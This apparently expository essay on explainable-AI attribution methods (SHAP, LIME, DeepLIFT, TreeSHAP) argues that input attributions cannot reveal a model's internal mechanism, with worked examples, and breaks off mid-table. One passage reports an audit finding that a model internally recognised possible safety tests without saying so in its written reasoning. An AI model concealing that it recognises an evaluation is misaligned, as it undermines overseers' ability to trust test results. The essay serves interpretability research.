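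On the scorecard, we can calculate these scores for the applicant's "high-risk" label, which starts at 10 points. Her late payment and her credit use are sufficient to guarantee the label, because they give her 15 points and the other features can take away at most 3. Her late payment is also sufficient when combined with her nine accounts, her age and her lack of a home loan, because these four features leave her with 10 points even if she uses no credit. These are the only minimal sufficient sets, and together they include every feature, so every feature is relevant. The corrected scores are 0.55 for the late payment, 0.30 for credit use, and 0.05 for each of the other three. They show how much each feature helps to secure the label, but not whether it adds or takes away points, or how many.

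Checking every possible input is too slow for a complex model. Marques-Silva and colleagues therefore wrote a program, nuSHAP, that treats a set of features as sufficient if no case in a sample contradicts this. This weakens the guarantee, because the sample may omit a contradicting case. Suppose the sample for the two-feature model contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1). Fixing x₂ at 1 then excludes (0, 0), the only case with a different output, so x₂ seems sufficient and gets a score of ½, although it is irrelevant in the full model. The researchers acknowledge that explanations based on a sample may not fully reflect the model, but they also describe nuSHAP as guaranteed not to mislead, which is true only relative to the sample.

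The researchers compared nuSHAP's rankings with those of the SHAP software on 11 datasets, using the same samples for both. The average rank-biased overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers and 0.70 on a small logic problem, but 0.05 on one large table and zero on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that SHAP's rankings were misleading in almost all the tests. But they used their own score as the standard of correctness, so the comparison shows how often the two methods differ, not which one a user should prefer.

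### Relevance and average contribution

A defender of SHAP can reply that relevance and average contribution are different quantities, so a measure of one needn't match the other. Consider a borrower who has never paid late but is using 150% of her credit limit. Like the applicant, she is 45, has nine accounts and no home loan, and scores 16. Her credit use alone guarantees the "high-risk" label, because the other features can't bring her score below 12. Her clean payment record is therefore irrelevant to the label. SHAP still gives the record −1.8, because her score is 1.8 points lower than it would be with an average record.

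*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this kind of defence. It argues that, whatever the scores mean, they mislead people when a crucial feature gets zero. It also quotes an influential 2010 paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, which said that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. That is true if "no influence" means that the feature adds nothing to any coalition, but not if it means that the feature can't change this particular prediction, which is how a loan applicant would probably understand it. The criticism is therefore valid against a common description of SHAP, but it doesn't show that average contributions are meaningless.

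Exact marginal SHAP always gives zero to a feature that the model never reads. But *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) reports that SHAP software marked some inputs as relevant although all their connections to the network's hidden layer had a weight of zero. The likely cause is sampling error in the SHAP estimates, not the choice of value function.

Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025) study how to assign responsibility for the answers to database queries. In *Shapley Revisited*, they agree that giving irrelevant features a score of zero is a natural requirement and that SHAP violates it. They propose scoring a feature by adding up weights for the minimal sufficient sets that contain it. But deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of classifier, which means no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Any score that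 is zero for exactly the irrelevant features would show which features are relevant, so it must be at least as hard to compute. For database queries, they expect no single best measure of responsibility, and suggest looking for further properties that would help users choose a measure for each application.

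## Why input attributions do not identify the internal computation

If the lender replaced the scorecard's arithmetic with a stored list of totals for all 256 combinations of features, every SHAP and LIME value would stay the same, so an auditor could not tell from the attributions whether the lender's software calculated the total or looked it up.

The argument behind this example has two premises:

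1. LIME and marginal SHAP calculate attributions only from the outputs a model gives on inputs they select.
2. Different mechanisms can compute the same function, meaning that they give the same output on every possible input.

Each method therefore returns the same numbers for every mechanism that computes a given function, provided the settings and random draws are the same. So the numbers can't show which mechanism the model uses.

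Even someone who knew a model's whole function would not know the mechanism that computes it. This limit is separate from the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which concerns what an attribution does not determine about the function itself.

### Two bits, two programs

The function "exclusive or" takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One program computes it with the formula x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. Another stores the four answers in a table and looks up the right one.

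For the case (1, 1), both programs output 0. If the four combinations of bits are equally common in the background data, the average output is 0.5. Knowing that one bit is 1 leaves the average at 0.5, because the other bit is as likely to be 0 as 1. Marginal SHAP therefore gives each bit

½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(0 − 0.5) = −0.25

This calculation uses only outputs, so it gives the same result for the formula and the table. LIME can't distinguish them either. With its default weights for tabular data, many copies and no penalty on the coefficients, it gives each bit a coefficient of about −0.22 for both programs.

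The two SHAP values also leave out something important about the function. In exclusive or, the bits act only jointly, since neither one changes the average output by itself. In the model 1 − 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, each bit acts separately. Yet at (1, 1) this additive model has the same output, the same base value and the same attributions. The two functions differ in the other three cases:

| Bits | Exclusive or: output | Exclusive or: attributions | Additive model: output | Additive model: attributions |
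|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | −0.25, −0.25 | 0 | −0.25, −0.25 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | +0.25, +0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25, +0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | +0.25, +0.25 | 0.5 | +0.25, −0.25 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −0.25, −0.25 | 1 | +0.25, +0.25 |

A method that also scored pairs of features could show in a single explanation that the features act jointly. But if it used only the models' outputs, it would still give the formula and the table the same scores.

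### What attributions can rule out

Attributions are still evidence about mechanisms, because a mechanism has to produce the function that the attributions describe. In an additive model, the attribution of x₁ depends only on the value of x₁. For exclusive or, the attribution of x₁ is −0.25 at (1, 1) and +0.25 at (1, 0), although x₁ is 1 in both cases. Together, these two explanations rule out every mechanism that only adds up a separate term for each bit. If a feature's exact marginal SHAP value is not zero, the model must also read that feature.

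Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) defend this use of behaviour in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain trained neural networks by finding their internal mechanisms. Its practitioners often contrast it with studying outputs, a contrast that Williams and colleagues call misleading. They recommend testing edge cases and examining how models break down, because particular algorithms can leave recognisable signatures in a model's behaviour.

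Two small neural networks that compute exclusive or illustrate why input attributions do not identify the internal computation. Both use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

- The counting network computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Its first unit counts the bits that are on, and its second corrects the count when both are on.
- The comparing network computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Each unit responds when one bit is on and the other is off.

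The networks agree on all four combinations of bits. But when both inputs are 0.5, the counting network outputs 1 and the comparing network outputs 0. A researcher could tell them apart with this one query, without looking inside either. SHAP would never make the query if both the case being explained and the background data contained only zeros and ones.

Querying can therefore distinguish candidate mechanisms only if their outputs differ on some input. Real networks that give the same outputs on a test set usually differ on some input outside it. But if the formula and the table accept only bits, their outputs match on every possible input, so querying cannot distinguish them.

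### A limit that began as a virtue

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs. They require an attribution method to give such networks identical attributions, even if the networks compute their outputs differently, and call this requirement implementation invariance.

Sundararajan and colleagues start from the idea that attribution means assigning credit for an output to the inputs, without reference to how the network is built. They add that a network may have more parameters than its function needs, so two different sets of parameter values can produce the same function. Training may arrive at either set depending on its random starting point, and they consider it undesirable for attributions to differ for that reason.

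This is a good requirement for explaining outputs. A loan applicant's explanation should not change because the lender rewrote its software without changing any score. But an auditor who asks about the internal steps wants the details that a method must ignore to meet the requirement. The requirement is consistent with the purpose Sundararajan and colleagues gave for attribution, which was to understand a network's input–output behaviour.

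Some attribution methods do depend on how the model is implemented. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that SHAP satisfies the axiom of implementation invariance, while DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods for neural networks, do not. Both of these methods pass credit backwards from the output through each layer. At each unit, DeepLIFT multiplies the credit by the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input, with both changes measured between a baseline and the case being explained.

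If neither input can be negative, a network can compute ReLU(x₁ − 1 − x₂) with one unit, or with two as ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − x₂). When the inputs change from a baseline of (0, 0) to (3, 1), the output of both networks rises from 0 to 1. One way to assign each input credit for this rise is to multiply its change by the weight and the ratio of output change to input change at each unit it passes through. In the one-unit network, the unit's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the ratio is ½, and x₁ gets 3 × ½ = 1.5 while x₂ gets −0.5. In the two-unit network, the ratio is ⅔ for the inner unit and 1 for the outer unit, so x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets −1. SHAP with the same baseline gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

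Someone who already knew that the two networks compute the same function could infer from their different DeepLIFT attributions that they compute it differently. But the values 2 and −1 are not enough to work out that one network has an inner unit, or what that unit does. Path-dependent TreeSHAP, which uses the splits stored in decision trees, also breaks the axiom.

An attribution method that uses a network's parameters also does not necessarily reveal how the network works. Integrated Gradients calculates gradients by working backwards through the layers, but two networks that compute the same function have the same gradients, even if they compute it differently.

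### Treating neurons as the players

Shapley values can describe the inside of a network if its internal components are the players. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares methods that assign credit to inputs, to training data and to internal components such as neurons and layers. It finds that all three groups use the same few techniques: changing something and observing the output, computing gradients, and fitting linear approximations. One of the component methods it covers, Neuron Shapley, applies Shapley's formula to neurons.

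The two networks for exclusive or can serve as an example. In each, the output is a weighted sum of two hidden units, so a unit's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value in this case and its average value. At (1, 1), the results are:

| Unit | Value | Average value | Weight | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting network, first unit | 2 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Counting network, second unit | 1 | 0.25 | −2 | −1.5 |
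| Comparing network, first unit | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Comparing network, second unit | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | −0.25 |

Both pairs add up to −0.5, the difference between this output and the average, but the pairs differ. The obstacle to identifying a mechanism is therefore SHAP's usual choice of players, not Shapley's formula. Even so, a researcher can't tell from the value +1 that the unit counts bits, and would have to record the unit's activity on other inputs or read its weights to learn that.

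### Whether an explanation must be wrong

Rudin makes a more general argument against post-hoc explanations. If an explanation were completely faithful to the original model, she writes, it would equal that model, and nobody would need the original. So any explanation that differs from the model must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and a user who can't identify those cases can't rely on the explanation in any case.

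The argument applies to any explanation used as a substitute for the model. LIME's surrogate is one such explanation, and it predicted 17.8 points for the loan applicant whose score was 16. SHAP values are also inaccurate when used this way. For exclusive or at (1, 1), they form the explanation model 0.5 − 0.25z₁ − 0.25z₂, which gives 0.25 when only one bit is known, although the average output is 0.5.

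Rudin's conclusion follows only if an explanation has to reproduce the whole model. An explanation can instead be a true but incomplete statement about the model. For example, the applicant's late payment has a Shapley value of exactly +7.2 relative to the average borrower described earlier. That is true of the scorecard, though it leaves out most of what the card does. Even an explanation that reproduced every output would not necessarily match the internal computation, as the table and the formula show.

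The reply doesn't address Rudin's complaint that explanations often leave out what the user needs. In her example, a network classified a picture of a husky. A saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that matter to an output, looked essentially the same for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Such a map may correctly show where the relevant pixels are without showing how the network uses them. Rudin also criticises showing only the map for the correct class, because this hides the problem. She recommends using interpretable models from the start.

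### Faithfulness to the outputs and to the steps

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents how a model reached its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urge researchers to separate faithfulness from other qualities they want in an explanation. They also argue that classifying explanations as either faithful or unfaithful may set an unrealistic standard, and they propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead.

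Faithfulness can be measured by degree for an approximation such as LIME, whose surrogate can be closer to the model or further from it, but this doesn't settle what the explanation should be faithful to. "How a model reached its output" can mean how the output depends on the inputs, or the steps in between. SHAP can be perfectly faithful to that dependence without showing any of the steps. A test that only runs the model must give an explanation the same faithfulness score whether the model computes a formula or looks up the same outputs in a table, so a high score is no evidence about the steps.

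Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) argue in *Aligned explanations in neural networks* that SHAP and LIME are used to look for attributions inside models that mostly contain none. They propose a stricter standard, explanatory alignment, which requires the explanation to be part of the computation. The model itself must produce the attributions, combine them into the prediction by a simple operation, and apply them to features that people can understand.

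Their networks, called PiNets, meet these conditions in two stages. A neural network first computes a coefficient for each feature from the input. The model then multiplies each feature by its coefficient and adds up the results. A user can check the last step by hand, as with a scorecard, except that the coefficients change from case to case.

Lobet and Chiaromonte tested PiNets on artificial images whose correct attributions were known. One version, with a very simple second half, classified the images accurately, but its coefficients picked out the relevant shapes barely better than chance. Versions with a more suitable design did much better. An explanation can be part of the computation without being informative, so Lobet and Chiaromonte treat alignment as one of four criteria. The others are that an explanation should pick out relevant signals, not depend on irrelevant context, and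 suffice to recover the prediction.

Alignment also doesn't explain where the coefficients come from. A PiNet can compute exclusive or with different sets of coefficients. If they are 1 − x₂ for x₁ and 1 − x₁ for x₂, both are 0 at (1, 1). If they are 1 − 2x₂ for x₁ and 1 for x₂, they are −1 and +1 at the same input. Both versions compute the function correctly, and each explanation accurately describes its own model's last step. Neither explanation shows how the first stage computed the coefficients, which is where one bit affects the coefficient of the other. Lobet and Chiaromonte acknowledge that their design moves the black box into the coefficients.

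### What philosophers mean by a mechanism

Philosophers of science have studied mechanistic explanation mainly in biology and neuroscience. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) applies their work to neural networks. Machamer and colleagues describe a mechanism as entities and their activities, organised so that they produce the behaviour to be explained. According to Bechtel and his co-authors, scientists find a mechanism by breaking the system into parts and operations (decomposition) and working out which part performs which operation (localisation). They may then build a model from the parts to see whether it behaves as expected (recomposition).

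For the counting network, decomposition gives two operations, counting the bits and correcting the count when both are on. Localisation assigns each operation to a hidden unit. Rabiza's real example is a 2021 OpenAI project on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. The researchers studied a group of neurons that detects curves, described the algorithm it seemed to use, and set out to rebuild that algorithm in a new network.

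By this standard, a list of input attributions is not a mechanistic explanation, because the mechanism works on the inputs, which are not among its parts. The attributions describe the behaviour to be explained. Rabiza gives saliency methods a supporting role because they can help researchers find candidate parts, which further experiments must confirm.

Williams and colleagues stress that a mechanistic explanation helps people intervene, because it shows what would happen if they changed a part. Changing one entry in the table for exclusive or alters the output for one combination of bits, whereas changing the coefficient of x₁ in the formula alters it for both combinations in which x₁ is 1. Nobody could predict this difference from the SHAP values.

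Williams and colleagues also reject the assumption that every network has one true decomposition. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on their purpose. A network can likewise have several correct descriptions, for example one in terms of single multiplications and another in terms of groups of neurons. The problem for SHAP remains, because the formula and the table are competing accounts of what a program does rather than descriptions of one program at two levels. At most one of them is true of any particular program.

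### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Another way to test a method is to check whether it finds an explanation where there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for making thousands of comparisons at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on neural networks has produced many similar results.

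In a 2018 study, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image networks with random ones. Some gradient-based saliency maps still looked plausible. A map that hardly changes when the network loses everything it has learned can't be explaining what the network learned.

Méloux and colleagues ran a small demonstration on BERT, a language model, with random weights. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and recorded its internal activity. Several patterns in that activity correlated with whether the review was positive. A probe, a simple classifier trained on internal activity, also predicted the sentiment better than chance. An untrained network can carry such information because it still turns different words into different numbers, so a probe can detect the information even if the network doesn't use it.

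A network with random weights computes a function, and its exact SHAP values describe that function correctly, but they are not evidence that the network has learned anything. For example, a random model might happen to give late payments a large positive weight, and its attributions would then look like those of a sensible credit model. If randomising a model's weights changes its outputs, its SHAP values will generally change too. That shows only that SHAP values depend on the function the model computes, so it doesn't help to identify the mechanism.

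Méloux and colleagues recommend running every analysis on randomised copies of the network as well, and measuring how often the copies give a result as strong as the trained network's. A few copies can be enough. If the trained network gives a stronger result than all of 20 random copies, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 21, just under 5%. In their tests on probes, the comparison removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. They call this comparison a very low bar, because beating a random network doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits.

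### Token attributions and internal activity in language models

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and SHAP and LIME can treat these tokens as features.

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of the country that contains Marseille, and it answers "Paris". The attributions would probably be largest for "capital" and "Marseille", because removing either word makes the answer less likely. A large attribution for an irrelevant word would be a useful warning. But the model might first identify the country as France and then find its capital, or it might have stored a direct link between Marseille and Paris. If both mechanisms give the same probabilities for all the altered prompts, the token attributions will be identical.

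Researchers can investigate the difference with methods that work on the model's internal activity. Zhang and colleagues describe one group of these methods, causal mediation analysis, which involves running the model normally, running it again with something changed, and measuring how the output depends on a particular internal component. In the Marseille example, researchers might look for activity that represents France and replace it with activity recorded from a prompt about an Italian city. If the answer changed to "Rome", that would be evidence for the two-step route.

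Other tools, such as Anthropic's Jacobian lens, turn internal activity into words. The lens uses the average effect of small changes in that activity to read out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary results for an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups similar activity, calculates a separate average for each group and gives little weight to groups that produce poor readings. In their tests, it was better than two earlier versions at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, which in the Marseille example would include "France". The new lens also uses layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the methods that Sundararajan and colleagues faulted for depending on the implementation.

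A Natural Language Autoencoder produces longer descriptions of a model's internal activity. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* explains that one part translates the activity into text and another tries to reconstruct the activity from that text. Anthropic used it to audit its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model refused to blackmail an engineer and never mentioned in its written reasoning that the situation might be a test, but the descriptions of its internal activity included phrases such as "safety evaluation context". In 10 of 16 evaluations, the system detected signs more than 5% of the time that the model recognized it might be in a test, while the model hardly ever mentioned this in its written reasoning.

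Token attributions could have shown which words in the scenario affected the refusal, but not whether the model represented the scenario as a test. The generated descriptions need checking too, because training rewards text from which the activity can be reconstructed, and such text isn't necessarily true.

### When internal methods give several answers

Looking inside a network doesn't guarantee a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic interpretability's criteria identify a unique explanation of a given behaviour. In networks small enough to search exhaustively, they found many incompatible explanations that met the criteria, even when the networks had random weights. Many remained when they kept only explanations that were both accurate and as small as possible.

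One cause is redundancy. A network could contain both the counting network and the comparing network and output the larger of their two results. Disabling either part would not change the output when the inputs are bits. Two researchers who each tested a different part would both find their part sufficient to explain the behaviour. Similarly, disabling a component that seemed important in a real language model can have little effect because other components do the same job.

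Another cause is that several descriptions can fit the same part of a model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes a neuron in an image network that responds to foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, a pairing that suggested an arbitrary mixture of concepts. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire reinterpreted the neuron as detecting pointed objects. It also responds to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The wider description is better supported because it fits more observations. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that it is hard to be sure such a description is complete, since the neuron may have a different role in combination with others.

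Internal methods have an advantage over SHAP and LIME because researchers can reduce the ambiguity with more experiments. In the redundant network, disabling both parts at once would show that each was a backup for the other. For exclusive or, no further run of SHAP or LIME could distinguish the formula from the table. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report all the explanations that fit equally well, rather than an arbitrary one. They add that this applies even if someone believes a network implements one true algorithm, because researchers still need evidence to identify that algorithm.

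Two leading research teams have scaled back their efforts to explain models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, but now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models' internal activity and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their outputs show less about how they reach an answer.

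## When two models with the same scores must have the same attributions

A lender comparing two credit models may know only that they are about equally accurate, or that both give one applicant 16 points. Whether their attributions must match depends on which inputs both models score the same and which inputs the explanation method uses.

### Six ways for two models to be the same

Two models can be the same in these ways, from the weakest to the strongest:

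1. They are about equally accurate.
2. They give a particular case the same label.
3. They give that case the same score.
4. They give the same score on every real input, meaning every input that can occur in the data.
5. They are functionally equivalent, so they also agree on artificial inputs.
6. They have the same mechanism.

Each of the last four guarantees the one before it, provided both models use the same threshold to assign the label. Neither equal accuracy nor a shared label guarantees the other. For example, two binary classifiers that are each 90% accurate disagree on 20% of all cases if they never make a mistake on the same case.

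Researchers call a set of almost equally accurate models a Rashomon set. As *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) explains, the name goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman, who wrote about a "Rashomon effect". He took the term from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines the set as

R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f_ref) + ε}

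Here F is a class of models, L is the expected error, f_ref is a reference model and ε is the tolerance. Whether a model belongs to the Rashomon set depends on all four choices. The reference can be the best model in the class or a rule already in use, such as a hospital's flowchart for predicting how severe an injury is. *Interpretable Machine Learning* gives the rule of thumb that the set is probably large if several very different kinds of model perform about equally well after training.

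Models in a Rashomon set can differ in their predictions, their explanations or both. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) uses "predictive multiplicity" for conflicting predictions and "explanation multiplicity" for several equally plausible explanations of one case. Models in a Rashomon set don't have to agree on a prediction, but *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) looks only at models that do, and calls conflict between their explanations the "Explanation Lottery".

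The table shows what each kind of sameness between two models guarantees about their attributions for one real case. It assumes that both explanations use the same method, settings, background data and random draws. It also assumes that SHAP averages are computed exactly and that marginal SHAP takes the values of all absent features from one background row at a time. The last column applies only to decision trees.

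| The two models have | Conditional SHAP | Marginal SHAP | LIME | Path-dependent TreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal accuracy | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| the same label for the case | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| the same score for the case | the sum, if average scores are equal | the sum, if average scores are equal | nothing | the sum, if average scores are equal |
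| the same scores on all real inputs | every value | the sum | nothing | the sum |
| functional equivalence | every value | every value | every value | the sum |
| the same mechanism | every value | every value | every value | every value |

### The same score for one applicant

SHAP values add up to the case's score minus the average score. If both scores are the same for two models, their SHAP values must have the same sum, but the individual values can differ.

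The lending scorecard gives the applicant 16 points and the average borrower 3.7. Suppose a second card uses 18 points instead of 10 for the share of credit in use and 6 instead of 9 for a past late payment, then subtracts 1.8 points from everyone's total. It scores the other three features as before. The applicant, who uses 60% of her credit, gets 10.8 + 6 + 1 − 1.8 = 16 points, and the average is still 3.7.

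| Feature | Attribution, original card | Attribution, second card |
|---|---|---|
| Share of credit in use | +3.0 | +5.4 |
| Past late payment | +7.2 | +4.8 |
| Other three features | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| Total | +12.3 | +12.3 |

The late payment is the main reason for her score on the original card, but her credit use is the main reason on the second. Both explanations are correct, because the cards respond differently to these features. A borrower with the same late payment and no credit in use would get 10 points from the original card and 5.2 from the second.

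If two models give an applicant the same score but have different average scores, their SHAP values have different sums. A shared label guarantees even less, because one card could give the applicant 11 points and another 20, and both would label her "high-risk". LIME's coefficients don't have to add up to any particular total, so a shared score does not constrain them.

### The same scores on all real inputs

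Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the data, and both are 1 in half the cases and −1 in the other half. One model outputs x₁, another outputs x₂, and a third outputs their average. All three give the same score on every real input, but on the artificial input (1, −1) they output 1, −1 and 0.

For the case (1, 1), the attributions of x₁ and x₂ are:

| Model | Conditional SHAP | Marginal SHAP | LIME |
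|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (½, ½) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| x₂ | (½, ½) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (1, 1) |

Conditional SHAP splits the credit equally for all three models, as it did for the model that ignored a duplicate feature. Either feature determines the other, so every model's average output is 1 whichever feature is known.

Marginal SHAP keeps x₁ = 1 and takes x₂ from the background, which produces (1, −1) half the time. So the average output with only x₁ known is 1 for the model x₁, 0 for the model x₂ and ½ for their average. LIME draws the two features separately, so it also uses (1, −1). The LIME coefficients in the table assume the default weights for tabular data, many copies and no penalty.

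The argument about conditional SHAP applies to any two models that agree on all real inputs, because conditional SHAP averages only over real inputs. But because the explanations agree, an auditor could not use them to tell which of the three models used x₂ directly.

The guarantee holds only for exact conditional averages. Software may estimate these averages by generating replacement values, which can produce artificial inputs. The models can disagree on those inputs, so the estimates can differ too.

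Marginal SHAP also gives the same attributions to two models that agree on real inputs if every artificial combination of feature values it creates can occur in the data. This condition holds when the features are independent.

Someone can deliberately build a model that matches another on real data but receives different explanations.

### Almost the same scores

A lender usually can't check every real input. If two models agree on 1,000 randomly chosen borrowers, she can be 95% confident only that they agree on at least 99.7% of borrowers. Two separately trained models seldom agree exactly, so she also needs to know whether small differences in scores can produce large differences in attributions.

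Models with similar scores must have similar conditional SHAP values on average. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, proved that the root-mean-square distance between two models' lists of conditional SHAP values, taken over all real cases, is never greater than the root-mean-square difference between their scores. If two scorecards differ by half a point in this sense, their conditional attributions differ by at most half a point. The attributions for an individual borrower can differ by more, because the bound applies to the average over all cases.

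No such bound holds for marginal SHAP when features are strongly dependent. In one of Miroshnikov and colleagues' examples, two features, x₁ and x₂, are nearly copies of each other. Suppose each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, and equals a shared value plus its own independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. A third feature, x₃, is unrelated to them. The models x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and 2x₁ + x₃ then give scores that typically differ by about 0.014. But when x₁ and x₂ are both close to 1, marginal SHAP gives them attributions of about (1, 1) in the first model and (2, 0) in the second, while conditional SHAP gives about (1, 1) in both.

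The gap can also be much larger than the scores. With the same two near-copies, the scores of the model 10(x₁ − x₂) have a standard deviation of only 0.14. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.99, the score is 0.1, but the marginal attributions are +10 and −9.9. Such models can arise by accident, because linear regression on nearly identical features often produces large coefficients with opposite signs. Miroshnikov and colleagues point out that this instability can cause trouble for organisations that retrain their models periodically. The explanations may change a lot between versions even when the scores hardly change.

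Every combination of values in this example can occur in principle, so two models with exactly equal scores on real inputs would have the same marginal SHAP values. If the scores are only nearly equal, the SHAP values can still differ a lot, because marginal SHAP often uses combinations that are extremely rare in the data. A large disagreement on those combinations adds very little to the average difference in scores.

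### The same function in different forms

Functional equivalence removes the problem for marginal SHAP and LIME, because the models then agree on artificial inputs too. Functionally equivalent models are common among small decision trees. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, listed every tree in the Rashomon sets of several datasets. They allowed trees up to three levels deep, measured each by its error rate plus a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, and kept those within 0.02 of the best. They then reduced each tree to a minimal logical formula, which is the same for any two trees that always give the same label. These are the averages over five splits of each dataset:

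| Dataset | Trees in the Rashomon set | Distinct functions |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (rearrest) | 12,785 | 2,135 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 1,409 |
| Wisconsin (breast cancer) | 24,052 | 4,657 |
| Coupon (accepting an offer) | 666 | 55 |

Between 80% and 92% of the trees repeated another tree's function. Some differed only by a last split with the same label on both sides, but many repeats remained after McTavish and colleagues removed those. A researcher who counts how many trees in a Rashomon set rely on a feature may therefore count some functions dozens of times. Correcting for this changed the estimated importance of age, juvenile offences and prior offences on the COMPAS data.

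McTavish and colleagues note that SHAP and LIME give the same results for equivalent trees, unlike Gini importance, which measures how much each feature's splits separate the labels. Suppose the label is 1 only if two independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be yes or no, are both yes. A tree can test either feature first. The feature it tests second gets twice the Gini importance of the first, although the order doesn't change any prediction.

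The invariance of SHAP and LIME holds only when two models match on the output being explained. McTavish and colleagues compare labels, but software often explains the probability stored in each leaf. Two leaves can have the same label but different probabilities, such as 10% and 40%, so trees that always agree on the label can still receive different SHAP values.

### What a difference in attributions proves

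If two models' exact marginal SHAP values for a case differ under the same settings, the models must give different scores to at least one input, but that input may be artificial. If their exact conditional SHAP values differ, they must give different scores to at least one real input.

Models that compute different functions must differ in their internal steps, but the difference may be as small as a changed constant. The two scorecards above, for example, multiply and add in the same way. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) studies pairs of models that choose the same class for the same input. It takes low agreement between their attributions as evidence that they rely on different features, but rightly does not treat it as conclusive evidence of different causal mechanisms.

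Matching attributions for one case prove much less, as the comparison of exclusive or with an additive model showed.

### Two trees that compute one function

Path-dependent TreeSHAP can give different attributions to functionally equivalent models because it uses each tree's structure. Its designers intended it as a fast way to estimate conditional SHAP. To find the value of a coalition, the algorithm starts at the top of the tree. If a split tests a known feature, it follows the branch that the case would take. If a split tests an absent feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by the share of training cases that went each way. For a model with many trees, it adds up the results.

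*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* gives an example with two trees and two features, each between −1 and 1. Both trees compute this function:

| | x₂ negative | x₂ positive |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ negative | output 2.03 (33% of cases) | output 1 (27%) |
| x₁ positive | output 2.03 (1%) | output 2 (39%) |

Tree 1 tests x₂ first. It outputs 2.03 if x₂ is negative and tests x₁ otherwise. Tree 2 tests x₁ first, then x₂ in both branches.

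When x₁ is negative and x₂ is positive, both trees output 1. Their average output is 0.34 × 2.03 + 0.27 × 1 + 0.39 × 2 = 1.740, so in each tree the attributions for x₁ and x₂ must add up to 1 − 1.740 = −0.740.

Suppose the algorithm knows only x₁. In tree 1, it reaches the split on x₂ first and has to average the two branches. The x₂-negative branch has 34% of the training cases and outputs 2.03. On the other branch, it follows the split for negative x₁ and gets 1. The result is

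0.34 × 2.03 + 0.66 × 1 = 1.350

In tree 2, it first follows the branch for negative x₁, which has 60% of the cases. Within that branch, 33 of every 60 cases have a negative x₂, so the result is

0.55 × 2.03 + 0.45 × 1 = 1.567

If the algorithm is given only x₂, tree 1 gives (27 × 1 + 39 × 2)/66 = 1.591 and tree 2 gives 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 2 = 1.400.

| Known features | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Marginal SHAP, both trees |
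|---|---|---|---|
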